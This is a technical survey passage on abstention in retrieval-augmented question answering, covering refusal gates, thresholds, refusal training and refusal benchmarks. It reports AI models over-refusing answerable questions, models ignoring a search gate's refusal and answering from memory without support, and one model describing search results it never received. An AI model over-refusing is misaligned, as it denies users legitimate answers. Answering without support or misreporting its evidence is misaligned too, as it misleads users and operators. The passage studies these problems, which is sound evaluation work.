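*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* examined refusals by the model itself. The study first tested what each model knew by sampling 16 answers to short factual questions without any passages. It then asked the same questions with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages, and counted how often the model refused questions it could answer from memory.

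Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer from memory. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5% of them. When one of the ten passages was relevant, it again refused none.

The model's refusals when given irrelevant passages were false only if it was allowed to answer from memory. If it was supposed to use only the passages, its mistake was that it still answered almost two thirds of all the questions it received.

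The study also tested whether training could improve the model's refusals. One method, R-tuning, uses questions without passages and teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to those it gets wrong. In-context fine-tuning adds passages to the training questions. The table shows two versions. One uses only irrelevant passages and teaches the model to refuse if it doesn't know the answer, and the other uses only relevant passages and teaches it always to answer. Good outcomes are right answers plus refusals of questions the model couldn't answer from memory.

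| Training | Ten irrelevant passages: known questions refused | Good outcomes | One relevant passage in ten: known questions refused | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 6.6% | 83.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | 17.1% | 78.7% |
| In-context, relevant passages | 0% | 40.0% | 0% | 82.7% |

R-tuning nearly doubled the model's refusals of known questions when the passages were irrelevant. It also made the model refuse some questions when a relevant passage was available, which defeats the purpose of retrieval. This probably happened because the training taught the model to rely on its memory and ignore the passages.

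In-context training with irrelevant passages gave the best results when all the passages were irrelevant, but the worst when one was relevant. In that case, the model refused 23.0% of all questions, even though every question came with a passage that could answer it. An operator who tested only with irrelevant passages would choose this method and then see many false refusals whenever the search found a relevant passage.

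The study proposes measuring the model's uncertainty twice, without passages and with them. If uncertainty is low without passages, or if the change suggests that the model can answer correctly, the system answers, with or without the passages. It applies a refusal threshold only to the remaining questions. With ten irrelevant passages and no extra training, this reduced refusals of questions the model could answer correctly to 28.2%, from 77.0% with a single uncertainty threshold. Good outcomes rose from 43.7% to 52.3%.

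The remedy lets the model answer from memory, so it doesn't help an operator who allows answers only from the passages. It also relies on uncertainty scores that are poor when the passages are irrelevant. On a set of Chinese questions, the study measured confidence by how often Qwen's sampled answers agreed. The average squared gap between confidence and correctness was 0.078 with one relevant passage among ten, but 0.261 with ten irrelevant ones. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

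#### Training on matched pairs

In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models for the stricter setting, where only the passages count. They made three versions of each training question. One had passages that supported the answer, another had the same passages plus misleading ones, and the last had only the misleading ones. The model learned to answer the first two versions and refuse the last, by minimising

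loss = −log P(answer | support) − log P(answer | support and misleading passages) − 0.5 × log P(refusal | misleading passages only).

Without the last term, the training doesn't cover what the model should do when support is missing. Li and colleagues compared the full method with versions that left out or changed part of it. The figures are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over four question sets.

| Training examples | Right answers with support | Unsupported questions answered |
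|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Refusals only | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, and refusals with passages from unrelated questions | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Answers, and refusals with matched misleading passages | 66.1% | 0% |

Refusal training doesn't have to cause false refusals. The model trained only on refusals refused everything, but the one trained on matched examples gave about as many right answers as the one that never refused. Matching matters because a model that sees refusals only with unrelated passages can learn to refuse when a passage is off topic, without checking whether it contains the answer.

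The training worked much less well on partial evidence. When the passages included only one of the documents that a multi-hop question needed, the model still answered 83% of the time. An operator with many such questions would still need to check separately that the passages are sufficient.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, trained models for systems that may answer from memory as well as from retrieved passages. They sorted questions by whether the answer was in the model's memory, the passages, both or neither. The model learned to prefer the right answer over "I don't know" when either source was enough, and to refuse when neither was. For Llama-3-8B, only memory was enough for about 3% of Natural Questions items and 15% of TriviaQA items. Allowing answers from memory would therefore change the number of false refusals more on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions.

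Sun and colleagues report good outcomes on 64–66% of questions for three Llama models, better than the other methods they compared. But when Li and colleagues trained their own version of the method, it answered every unsupported question and answered only 33.7% of supported questions correctly. The two groups used different models and tests, so the comparison doesn't show which result is typical. An operator should therefore measure both kinds of error again after any refusal training, with good and bad passages.

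### The price of a false-refusal budget

An operator can limit false refusals by setting a budget, the largest share of answerable questions that the system may refuse. Chandradevan and colleagues measured how many unanswerable questions a gate inside the search tool can catch within such a budget. The gate either passed the search results to the model or replaced them with a message that the search had found nothing reliable. The researchers ran 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA twice, once with the full index and once after removing the passages that contained the answer.

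Chandradevan and colleagues tested several gates. The simplest used 14 statistics of the search scores, such as the top score and its gap to the others. Another used a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores their relevance. They set the thresholds for these two gates on separate questions, aiming to refuse no more than 5% or 10% of answerable ones. The third gate, a strict language-model judge with no such limit, discarded passages it rated inadequate and refused if none remained. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with Natural Questions first in each cell and HotpotQA second.

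| Gate | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 31.5% / 28.0% |
| Search scores, 5% budget | 16% / 37% | 5.4% / 7.0% | 31.1% / 28.3% |
| Cross-encoder, 5% budget | 26% / 39% | 4.3% / 6.0% | 31.5% / 30.0% |
| Cross-encoder, 10% budget | 46% / 61% | 8.2% / 11.3% | 30.7% / 29.7% |
| Language-model judge | 61% / 71% | 28.4% / 34.3% | 30.4% / 27.0% |

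A question counts as refused here if the gate refused at least one search for it, whatever the model finally decided. The paper gives the judge's last refusal figure as 36% in its text but 34.3% in its detailed results.

Raising the cross-encoder's budget from 5% to 10% looks worthwhile. On Natural Questions, it caught about 21 more unanswerable questions per 100 and refused about 4 more answerable ones per 100. Replacing the cross-encoder with the judge caught another 15 unanswerable questions per 100 but refused another 20 answerable ones per 100.

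The comparison looks worse for the judge when most questions are answerable. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unanswerable. At the rates for Natural Questions, the cross-encoder with the 10% budget would refuse 46 unanswerable questions and 74 answerable ones. The judge would refuse 61 unanswerable questions, 15 more than the cross-encoder, and 256 answerable ones, 182 more.

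But the last column suggests that few of those refusals were false in the strict sense. The judge refused 28.4% of the answerable Natural Questions items, yet the share of right answers fell by only 1.1 percentage points, partly because Qwen3-8B would have got most of the questions wrong anyway. "Answerable" here also means answerable from the index, so the judge may have been right that some searches had returned nothing useful. The model could also search again after a refusal.

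On HotpotQA, the judge removed more right answers when the model was stronger. The share of right answers fell from 32.0% to 24.0% with Qwen3-32B, and from 54.0% to 45.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A budget for refused questions can therefore be a poor measure of the harm, and an operator should also count the right answers lost.

A budget may not carry over from one model to another either. Chandradevan and colleagues tuned the gates on searches written by Qwen3-8B. With Haiku, the 5% gate based on search scores refused 13.6% of answerable questions from Natural Questions and 12.3% from HotpotQA. Haiku ran about four to six searches per question and Qwen little more than one, so the gate had more chances to refuse wrongly. If each search has an independent 4% chance of a false alarm, four searches have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of producing at least one. Haiku's accuracy hardly changed,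 though, presumably because it could search again after a refusal.

The Harry Potter study shows the same trade-off for a gate based on similarity alone. As Mohammadian and Nemati made the gate more lenient over several configurations, its acceptance rate for questions about the books rose from 38% to 82%, and its blocking rate for other questions fell from 94.7% to 65.3%. The other questions included 50 on unrelated subjects and 25 on related topics the books don't cover, such as the films and their actors.

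At the most lenient setting, the gate blocked 43 of the 50 unrelated questions but only 6 of the 25 related ones. Similarity scores can separate questions about geography from questions about Harry Potter, but not questions about the books from questions about the films. Stronger instructions to use only the retrieved text barely helped, raising the small model's refusals of related questions from 12% to about 15%.

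The gate accepted 44 more questions about the books, but at the smaller model's success rate these would yield only about nine right answers. It also accepted 22 more questions that the books couldn't answer. The same threshold change might well be worthwhile with a better model.

### Models that ignore the gate

A gate in the search tool only works if the model declines to answer when the gate refuses a search. To test this separately from the gate's accuracy, Chandradevan and colleagues also used a perfect gate, which refused every search on unanswerable questions and none on answerable ones. Each refusal returned a message that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table shows how often each model then declined to answer an unanswerable question.

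| Model | Natural Questions: no gate | Perfect gate | HotpotQA: no gate | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 90.7% | 12.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 99.6% | 41.3% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 40.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.7% |

Sonnet and Opus answered from memory. On average they were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%, although the automatic grading probably marked some right answers as wrong. An operator who allows answers from memory might accept these results for low-stakes questions. If the passages are the only permitted source, all those answers are unsupported.

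Search-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, with rewards for matching the right answer but none for admitting ignorance. In 72% of the cases where it answered wrongly after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

The effect depended on the message's wording and position. Suggesting that the model try another search or answer "unknown" raised Haiku's refusals to 69.6% on Natural Questions and 91.7% on HotpotQA. A warning placed above the usual passages had almost no effect. Sonnet and Opus responded better to an instruction in the system prompt, but still refused only 17.3% of unanswerable questions on average.

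An operator who needs a firm rule should therefore enforce it outside the model. If the score is below the threshold, the software can send a refusal without asking the model for an answer.

### What an alternative is worth

The system doesn't have to choose between answering and refusing. It can search again, ask the user a question, give part of an answer or pass the question on. In the cost rule, a refusal is worth −*r*. If the alternative is worth *v* on average, the system should answer directly only when

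*p* ≥ (*c* + *v*) / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 4, a refusal worth nothing (*v* = 0) gives the usual threshold of 0.8. If a staff member could answer correctly at a cost of half the value of a right answer, *v* would be 0.5 and the threshold would rise to 0.9. A good alternative therefore justifies answering fewer questions directly.

How much an alternative to refusing helps depends on why the score was low. Another search may help if the first one missed the relevant passage, but not if the question has two meanings. Difficulty estimates can therefore be useful even when a single threshold is best, because they can help an operator choose what to do with questions that score below it.

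### Searching again

A second search can find passages that the first one missed, especially if it retrieves more passages or uses another method. In *AB-RAG*, Kamthan (2026) searched two collections of a few thousand passages. Retrieving 20 passages instead of 5 raised the share of needed passages found from 86.6% to 97.3% on HotpotQA and from 67.0% to 88.4% on TriviaQA. With 5 passages on TriviaQA, dense search found 66.9% of the needed passages and keyword search found 43.6%.

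AB-RAG uses confidence to decide when to fetch more passages:

1. Retrieve five passages and draft an answer.
2. Calculate confidence as 0.70 × the model's certainty + 0.05 × the similarity of answer and passages + 0.25 × the spread of the passages' relevance scores.
3. If confidence is at least 0.6, give the answer.
4. Otherwise add five passages and try again, up to three rounds in total.
5. After the last round, give the latest answer even if confidence is still low.

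The table compares this with always retrieving ten passages, using 200 questions in each test. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference wording exactly.

| Model and questions | Ten passages | AB-RAG | 95% interval for AB-RAG | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 34.5% | 34.5% | 28.5–41.0% | 1.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 39.5% | 45.0% | 38.5–52.0% | 1.90 |
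| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 32.5% | 33.0% | 26.5–39.5% | 1.36 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 35.5% | 40.0% | 33.5–47.0% | 1.81 |

Every result for ten passages lies within AB-RAG's interval, so the gains could be due to chance. A question-by-question comparison might show whether they are. More rounds didn't always improve accuracy. On TriviaQA, raising the confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the average number of rounds from 1.8 to 2.9 but left accuracy at 40.0%.

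Kamthan's results support refusing after the last round more strongly. On TriviaQA, Haiku's confidence stayed below 0.6 on 61 questions, and none of those answers matched the reference, so refusing them would have lost no answers scored as correct. Some may still have been correct, since exact matching marks "Wichita, Kansas" wrong when the reference is "Wichita". Of the 139 answers with higher confidence, 42.4% did not match, so an operator who tolerates few errors would also need a higher threshold.

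Repeated attempts also make a wrong answer more likely to get through. Suppose an unanswerable question has a 10% chance of clearing the threshold in each round. If the rounds are independent, the chance that it clears the threshold at least once in three rounds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Later rounds reuse the earlier passages, so the real increase may be smaller. The operator has to test the threshold on the complete loop, because a threshold that meets its error target with one search may miss it with three.

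#### When more searching does harm

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned the future, rested on a false premise or left out a necessary detail. Letting the models search raised the share of answerable questions they got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly refused from 54.7% to 47.7%.

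Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct refusals fell by more than half. Across the other eight models, correct refusals dropped by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, while right answers rose by almost 13. For most of these models, search was clearly better than no search.

Long searches are harder to justify. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, right answers levelled off after about seven searches, but correct refusals kept falling. Repeated searching also lowered correct refusals in the *Minecraft* test by Thakur and colleagues.

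One explanation is that documents usually record what people know and seldom say that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that there was no answer. The models correctly refused these questions about 90% of the time or more when all the relevant evidence retrieved indicated that there was no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support one.

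An operator could add documents that state what the corpus doesn't cover. When Xie and colleagues added ten such documents for each question, correct refusals rose by only 3.6 percentage points, possibly because the new documents ranked too low.

Better prompts helped more. Showing six of the models examples of good refusals raised correct refusals from 50.2% to 63.4%, while right answers fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. The drop in right answers varied by model, though. Just telling Llama-3.3-70B that it could refuse lowered its right answers by 5.5 points.

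A sensible policy is to search again once or twice when there are signs of a search failure in the log, changing the query or the search method each time, and to refuse if the score is still too low.

### Asking the user

If a question has several readings with different answers, asking the user which one they mean may be more useful than refusing. Results from Xie and colleagues suggest how much this could help. With search available, models correctly declined to give a direct answer to only 22.0% of questions with a missing detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" They correctly answered 80.6% of similar questions that included the detail, such as "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?"

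Not all the questions in the two groups were exact pairs, so the difference is only a rough guide. But it suggests that models can use the missing detail once they have it, and that detecting its absence is harder, as it was for Baidya's untrained system.

Some users will leave without replying to a clarifying question, and if the question was unnecessary, the effect is the same as a false refusal. The system should therefore ask only when the answer depends on the reply. If the search has missed the right passage, asking the user what they meant wastes their time.

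### Giving the supported part

A system can also remove the unsupported claims and keep the rest, which is most useful for long answers. If each sentence in a five-sentence draft has an independent 90% chance of being supported, all five will be supported only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Refusing every draft with an unsupported sentence would withhold 41% of them, even though most of their sentences are supported. MACI, the method from Noh and colleagues, filters answers claim by claim for this reason.

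For short-answer questions, the system can give a partial answer. If it has the passage naming the director of *Parasite* but not the one with his birth year, it can say that the director is Bong Joon-ho and that the passages don't give his birth year. For the redundancy question, it can quote the rule that employees qualify after two years of service, without saying whether this user does.

Models may not limit themselves to the supported part of an answer unprompted. The model that Li and colleagues trained to refuse still gave a full answer in 83% of cases with partial evidence. Getting it to give only the supported part would require a different prompt or further training, and a separate check on each claim. That check also has to catch missing qualifications. For example, "Employees qualify for redundancy pay" is misleading if the system has removed "after two years".

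Another option is to give the whole answer but label it as unsupported. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to quote the supporting text and answer when the passages are sufficient. When they are not, the model may give its best answer from memory, with a warning that the evidence is inadequate.

GRACE rewards the model for choosing correctly between these responses but doesn't score answers from memory. This avoids rewarding guesses, but the training also does nothing to make those answers accurate. Labelled answers from memory may suit general questions, where users can easily check them. In a medical or legal system that permits only cited sources, the operator should still count them as unsupported.

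### Passing the question on

A stronger model can correctly answer some of the questions that a weaker model wrongly refuses. With the same search tool, Opus 5.5 correctly answered 54.1% of the answerable Natural Questions items in the test by Chandradevan and colleagues, compared with 31.5% for Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, the figures were 58.3% and 28.0%. The gain on refused questions could be smaller, because they tend to be harder.

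The stronger model may answer every question it receives. Opus declined fewer than 5% of the unanswerable questions even when every search returned a refusal. If a cautious small model passes its doubtful questions to Opus without another check, Opus will answer from memory most of the questions that the small model would have correctly refused. The stronger model needs its own threshold, which the operator should set using the questions that the smaller model passes on, because they differ from ordinary traffic.

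A larger model isn't necessarily better at the task either. In the Harry Potter study, the larger of the two models answered 6 of the 100 questions about the books correctly and took about 61 seconds per answer. The smaller model answered 17 correctly and took about 21 seconds per answer.

A person can look beyond the corpus, contact a colleague or tell the user that no answer exists. The main limit is staff time. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the cross-encoder with a 10% budget would send 120 to staff, while the strict judge would send 317. If staff can handle only 120, the gate must refuse fewer questions or the system must prioritize those where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

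Staff replies can also show which refusals were false and why. If a staff member finds the answer in a document that the search missed, the operator can use that question as a new test case for the search. These cases come only from refused questions, so the operator still needs to grade a random sample of the system's answers.

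## Building test questions whose answerability is known

Grading live questions shows how a system behaves after release. To test a threshold before release, an operator needs questions already known to be answerable or unanswerable from a stated source.

The test set needs both answerable and unanswerable questions at every level of difficulty. Suppose it has 100 easy questions that the corpus answers and 100 hard ones that it doesn't. A rule that answers every easy question and refuses every hard one would get a perfect score, and the operator would learn only after release that the rule also refuses hard questions with good evidence.

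*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this hidden drawback can be. Its framework, UAEval4RAG, generates unanswerable requests for any corpus. The requests lack a necessary detail, rest on a false assumption, make no sense, need a format the system can't handle, are unsafe, or concern facts outside the corpus. Peng and colleagues gave a GPT-4 system three prompts of increasing strictness. A response to an unanswerable request counted as acceptable if it met the standard for that category of request, for example by asking for the missing detail.

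| Prompt | TriviaQA: right answers | TriviaQA: acceptable responses to unanswerable requests | MuSiQue: right answers | MuSiQue: acceptable responses to unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Stricter | 88.4% | 84.3% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Strictest | 74.8% | 83.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

The stricter prompt caused no apparent loss of right answers on TriviaQA, where most questions need one fact, but it lost about one in ten on the multi-hop questions of MuSiQue. The strictest prompt lost 15% of the right answers on TriviaQA and two-thirds of them on MuSiQue, and handled unanswerable requests hardly any better than the stricter one. An operator who tested only with easy answerable questions would have missed most of that loss.

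Some summary measures can hide false refusals even when the test set includes answerable questions. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models without retrieval on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They focus on the share of unanswerable questions that models refused, because precision, the share of refusals that were warranted, was generally high. But precision depends on the proportion of answerable and unanswerable questions in the test set. If a model refuses 600 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and 50 of 200 answerable ones, its precision is 92%, even though it refused a quarter of the answerable questions.

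### Four ways to make unanswerable questions

The simplest method is to take a question with a known answer and delete the passages that support that answer, as Chandradevan and colleagues did with their search index. The question stays the same, so its wording can't reveal which version is unanswerable. However, the answer may also appear in a passage that wasn't deleted. In *Lost at the End* (2026), which tested questions about images, 240 of 496 questions had at least two retrieved passages containing the answer. Each pair examined came from a single Wikipedia article, so deleting whole articles would be safer than deleting single passages.

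Whoever deletes the text that answers a question must also decide what to show the model instead. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained a model to refuse by pairing questions with random passages. It then refused 98.0% of the time when the test passage was random, but only 1.1% of the time when the passage discussed the question without answering it. Adding unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training raised the second figure to 99.9%. The two models would have scored about the same on a test that used only random passages. Unanswerable questions are even easier to identify when they come with no passages at all. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) points out that this was true of all 97 unanswerable questions in one competition's test set, so a system could identify every one by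 checking for missing text.

A second method is to alter the question or the passage. The tester can then control the kind of defect and how obvious it is, but the alteration may not have the intended effect, and real documents may not contain similar defects.

Third, a tester can ask about facts newer than the corpus. For UAEval4RAG's out-of-corpus questions, Peng and colleagues took key phrases from the corpus, collected recent news about them, and had a language model write questions from the news. They kept a question only if a search of the old corpus retrieved no passage containing the answer. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) also includes partly unanswerable questions, for which the corpus has some but not all of the necessary facts. These are worth including because Li and colleagues found that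 even a model trained to refuse may answer from partial evidence.

Testing with facts newer than the model's training data prevents it from answering from memory, but only until a model trains on those facts. Newer facts also tend to involve new names. Because no version of the old corpus can answer questions about them, the tester can't compare the same question with and without its evidence.

Finally, a tester can collect questions in which real users have assumed something false, such as those in CREPE, the web-forum set that Wagner used. These questions are realistic, but they usually have no matching answerable version, so if a system refuses them more often than answerable questions, the difference may come from their subjects. The right response also depends on the corpus. If the corpus contradicts the assumption, the system can give a supported answer by correcting the user and citing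 the passage. It should refuse only if the corpus doesn't settle the matter.

### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* uses alteration most systematically. It starts with 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with one passage, and 100 from GaRAGe, each with several documents. A language model then damages the questions or their passages by following instructions from a catalogue of 176, which covers six kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, a mismatch in the level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions that the facts can't settle.

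Each kind has three intensities. At low intensity the change is slight and the model should still answer. At medium and high intensity the model should refuse. Four models wrote the altered cases, and a case entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. This produced 1,600 cases from Natural Questions and 1,506 from GaRAGe. Of the Natural Questions cases, 536 are low-intensity and therefore answerable. A human expert checked 180 cases from each set and passed 93.1% of those from Natural Questions and 88.3% of those from GaRAGe.

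One published example shows how hard it is to be sure of a label. The original question is when the East India Company took control of India, and the reference answer is 1611. The altered version asks about "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, which makes the question ambiguous. But the original passage, as printed, mentions only that the company gained a foothold in 1611, so a careful model might refuse the original question too.

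The benchmark's tests covered more than 30 models, most of them now old. On the Natural Questions cases, GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable questions and answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable ones. The smaller o4-mini refused 17.8% and answered 21.5%. Among the leading models, those that refused fewer answerable questions tended to answer more unanswerable ones (a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates).

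A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. By that standard, Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the Natural Questions cases, with 73.0%. Its score fell to 36.1% on the GaRAGe cases, where DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%. Models often gave missing information as the reason when the real problem was ambiguity or the level of detail. The two error rates are more relevant to an operator who only needs a decision to answer or refuse.

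The paper's results on scale are more mixed than its conclusion that scale doesn't improve refusal. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across the OLMo-2 family, but it stayed below 17% for every size of Qwen 1.5. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

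*RefusalBench* tested calibration by having models state one of five confidence levels with each answer or refusal. In its detailed results, between 73% and 99% of responses used the highest level, which meant about 95% confidence. At that level, Claude 4 Sonnet was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 40.6%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.29 for Claude 4 Sonnet to 0.55 for GPT-4.1. The gap was smaller for refusals than for answers, even though a refusal with the wrong reason presumably counted as an error. Because so many responses share one level, a threshold on stated confidence can do very little to separate them.

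*RefusalBench* also leaves out hard answerable questions, because its base questions were ones that the leading models already answered correctly. That choice makes failures easier to attribute to the alterations. The three intensities describe how obvious the defect is, not how hard the original question was. A threshold that varies with difficulty could therefore refuse too many multi-hop questions and still do well on this benchmark.

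### DeclineCraft

*DeclineCraft* (October 2026), the *Minecraft* test by Thakur and colleagues, uses newer facts. It has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, and the same steps produced both kinds:

1. A language model reads three random passages from the old corpus and writes a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains.
2. A search finds passages related to the scenario, in the old corpus for an answerable question and in pages created after the cut-off for an unanswerable one.
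3. The model picks a fact from one of these passages and writes a question that requires it.
4. A different model checks the question against the old corpus.

The scenarios make the test harder and more realistic because they lead the search to familiar passages that lack the needed fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed them, the average rate of correct refusals rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, and all ten models tested improved.

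They ran 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended thinking, for 40 configurations in total. The prompt allowed models to use their own knowledge as well as the passages. The table shows averages over all 40. In the accuracy scores, partly correct answers get half marks and refusals get none.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correctly refused | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
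| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: answered | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search significantly raised correct refusals in 38 of the 40 configurations. Further searches significantly lowered correct refusals in 30 and added less than a point of accuracy. The extra passages explain part of the drop. In a test of 11 models, retrieving ten passages at once instead of five lowered correct refusals from 56.8% to 51.7%, and repeated searching lowered them to 44.9%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly refused a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off, when it had searched once. After further searches, it treated the name as another term for the Magma Cube and described that instead.

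#### Premise denial

A premise denial is an unsupported claim that the thing the user asked about doesn't exist, as in Qwen3 32B's reply about copper horse armor. How a test scores these replies can change which models look best. With one search, Command A correctly refused 69.7% of unanswerable questions, while the Qwen3.5 models averaged 35.1%. If premise denials also counted as correct, Command A would score 72.0% and the Qwen3.5 models would average 73.9%.

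Counting denials as wrong may not suit a corpus that is complete by definition, such as a shop's current price list. Thakur and colleagues didn't tell the models that the game might have newer items. Saying so in the prompt might reduce denials, but nobody has tested that here.

The scoring rule also affects conclusions about reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason step by step refused 24% less often on average than the models they came from. In *DeclineCraft*, when models had no retrieval, turning on thinking lowered correct refusals by 14 percentage points on average if premise denials counted as wrong, but not if they counted as correct. With one search, thinking made no clear difference on average, even if premise denials counted as wrong.

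#### What counts as answerable

Models attempted 97.3% of the answerable questions, although the default search had found the target passage for only 91.0%. So they must have attempted at least 70% of the questions whose target passage was missing, using memory, another passage or a guess. An operator who allows answers based only on the retrieved passages would count many of those attempts as unsupported.

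Thakur and colleagues also tried *RefusalBench*'s prompt, which tells models to answer only from the context, and gave them just the top passage. Models then refused 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. They also refused 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% under the prompt that let them use their memory. Many of these refusals may have been correct given the passage, because it was the one the question was based on only 46% of the time. But at most 54% of the answerable questions could be correctly refused for this reason, so a model that refused 78% must have refused at least 24 in every 100 despite having the right passage.

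Without the 700 answerable questions, the test would also have missed a drawback of training models to refuse. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to answer only from retrieved documents, correctly refused 89.3% of the 300 unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it came from. But it also refused 395 answerable questions, on which the original model scored 43.2%. That suggests roughly 170 false refusals for a system allowed to use memory.

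### Wrong labels and giveaways

Mislabelled test questions can lead an operator to set a threshold that causes false refusals. Suppose 30 of 300 questions labelled unanswerable have an answer in the corpus. A system that answers those 30 correctly and refuses the other 270 scores only 90%, and the operator may raise the threshold to fix errors the system didn't make.

Some questions are wrongly labeled unanswerable because the old corpus contains the answer. New wiki pages often repeat old information, so a supposedly new fact may already be there. When Thakur and colleagues compared three models as question writers, their checker rejected, for this reason, 17–20% of the drafts meant to be unanswerable.

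The check can also miss answers. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a set of test conversations, a question counts as unanswerable if the annotator found no relevant passage. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* notes that annotators' search tools can miss relevant text, especially for broad questions like how to open a small business. Thakur and colleagues' automatic check has a similar weakness because it covers only the passages that a search returns, although they also reviewed every unanswerable question by hand. If the tester checks labels with the same search that the system uses, both will miss the same passages, and the system's false refusals will look correct. A keyword search, a dense search and a person who knows the documents are less likely to all miss the same passages.

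Abdumalikov and colleagues explain that Natural Questions labels questions "unanswerable" both when annotators found no relevant passage and when the passage contains an answer that is hard to state briefly. Refusing the second kind of question could be a false refusal.

A model may know from memory an answer that the corpus lacks. To check for this, Thakur and colleagues asked the unanswerable questions without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data ended before any of the new pages existed. Its right answers must have been guesses, for example that a new copper tool works like the old iron one. No other model did better than this guessing, so the audit gave no sign that models had learned the new pages. Without this baseline, a tester might have mistaken a 15% score for evidence that a model had learned them.

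An invented corpus avoids the problem. *RECTIFY* (2026) uses 30 short documents about ten fictional companies, with 84 answerable and 16 unanswerable questions. This set is too small to certify a low rate of missed refusals, because a system that refused all 16 unanswerable questions could still have a true rate as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The documents are also much tidier than a real company's.

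Wording can also reveal whether a question is answerable, as it did in the SelfAware questions that Wagner tested. In *DeclineCraft*, a classifier given only the words of each question separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.80. This fell to 0.57 after Thakur and colleagues removed words that appear in page titles, so the classifier was relying mostly on the names of new items. This is a particular danger for a varying threshold, because a difficulty estimate trained on such questions could learn to raise the threshold whenever a question contains the word "copper". Keeping all questions about an item in the same set, either tuning or test, would expose this problem.

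### Labelling difficulty independently

To compare false refusals on easy and hard questions, a tester needs difficulty labels that don't come from the system under test. If "hard" means that the system gets the question wrong, no refusal of a hard question can count as false, whatever the threshold. It makes sense to use the system's failures to train a difficulty estimate, but not to sort the test questions.

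UAEval4RAG has a milder form of this problem. Peng and colleagues label its six categories easy, medium or hard according to how well the tested models handled them, so finding that those models do worst on the "hard" category adds no information.

Two question-generation methods define difficulty from the question and its evidence instead. *GRADE* (2025) writes questions about the end of chains of two to five facts. It sorts them into a grid by the number of steps and by how far the question is in meaning from the passages that support its answer. *MHTS* (2025) combines the same two properties into one score. The grid is more useful for setting thresholds because it keeps the properties separate, and search failures and reasoning failures need different fixes. Neither property covers ambiguity, so a tester has to label that separately.

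The distance between question and passages is independent only if the tester measures it with a different embedding model from the one in the search component. Otherwise, "hard" partly means that this system's own similarity score is low. The following procedure puts these ideas together:

1. Before running the system, list the passages that each answer needs. Remove them one at a time and have a person check whether the answer still follows. This catches supposedly multi-hop questions that need only one document.
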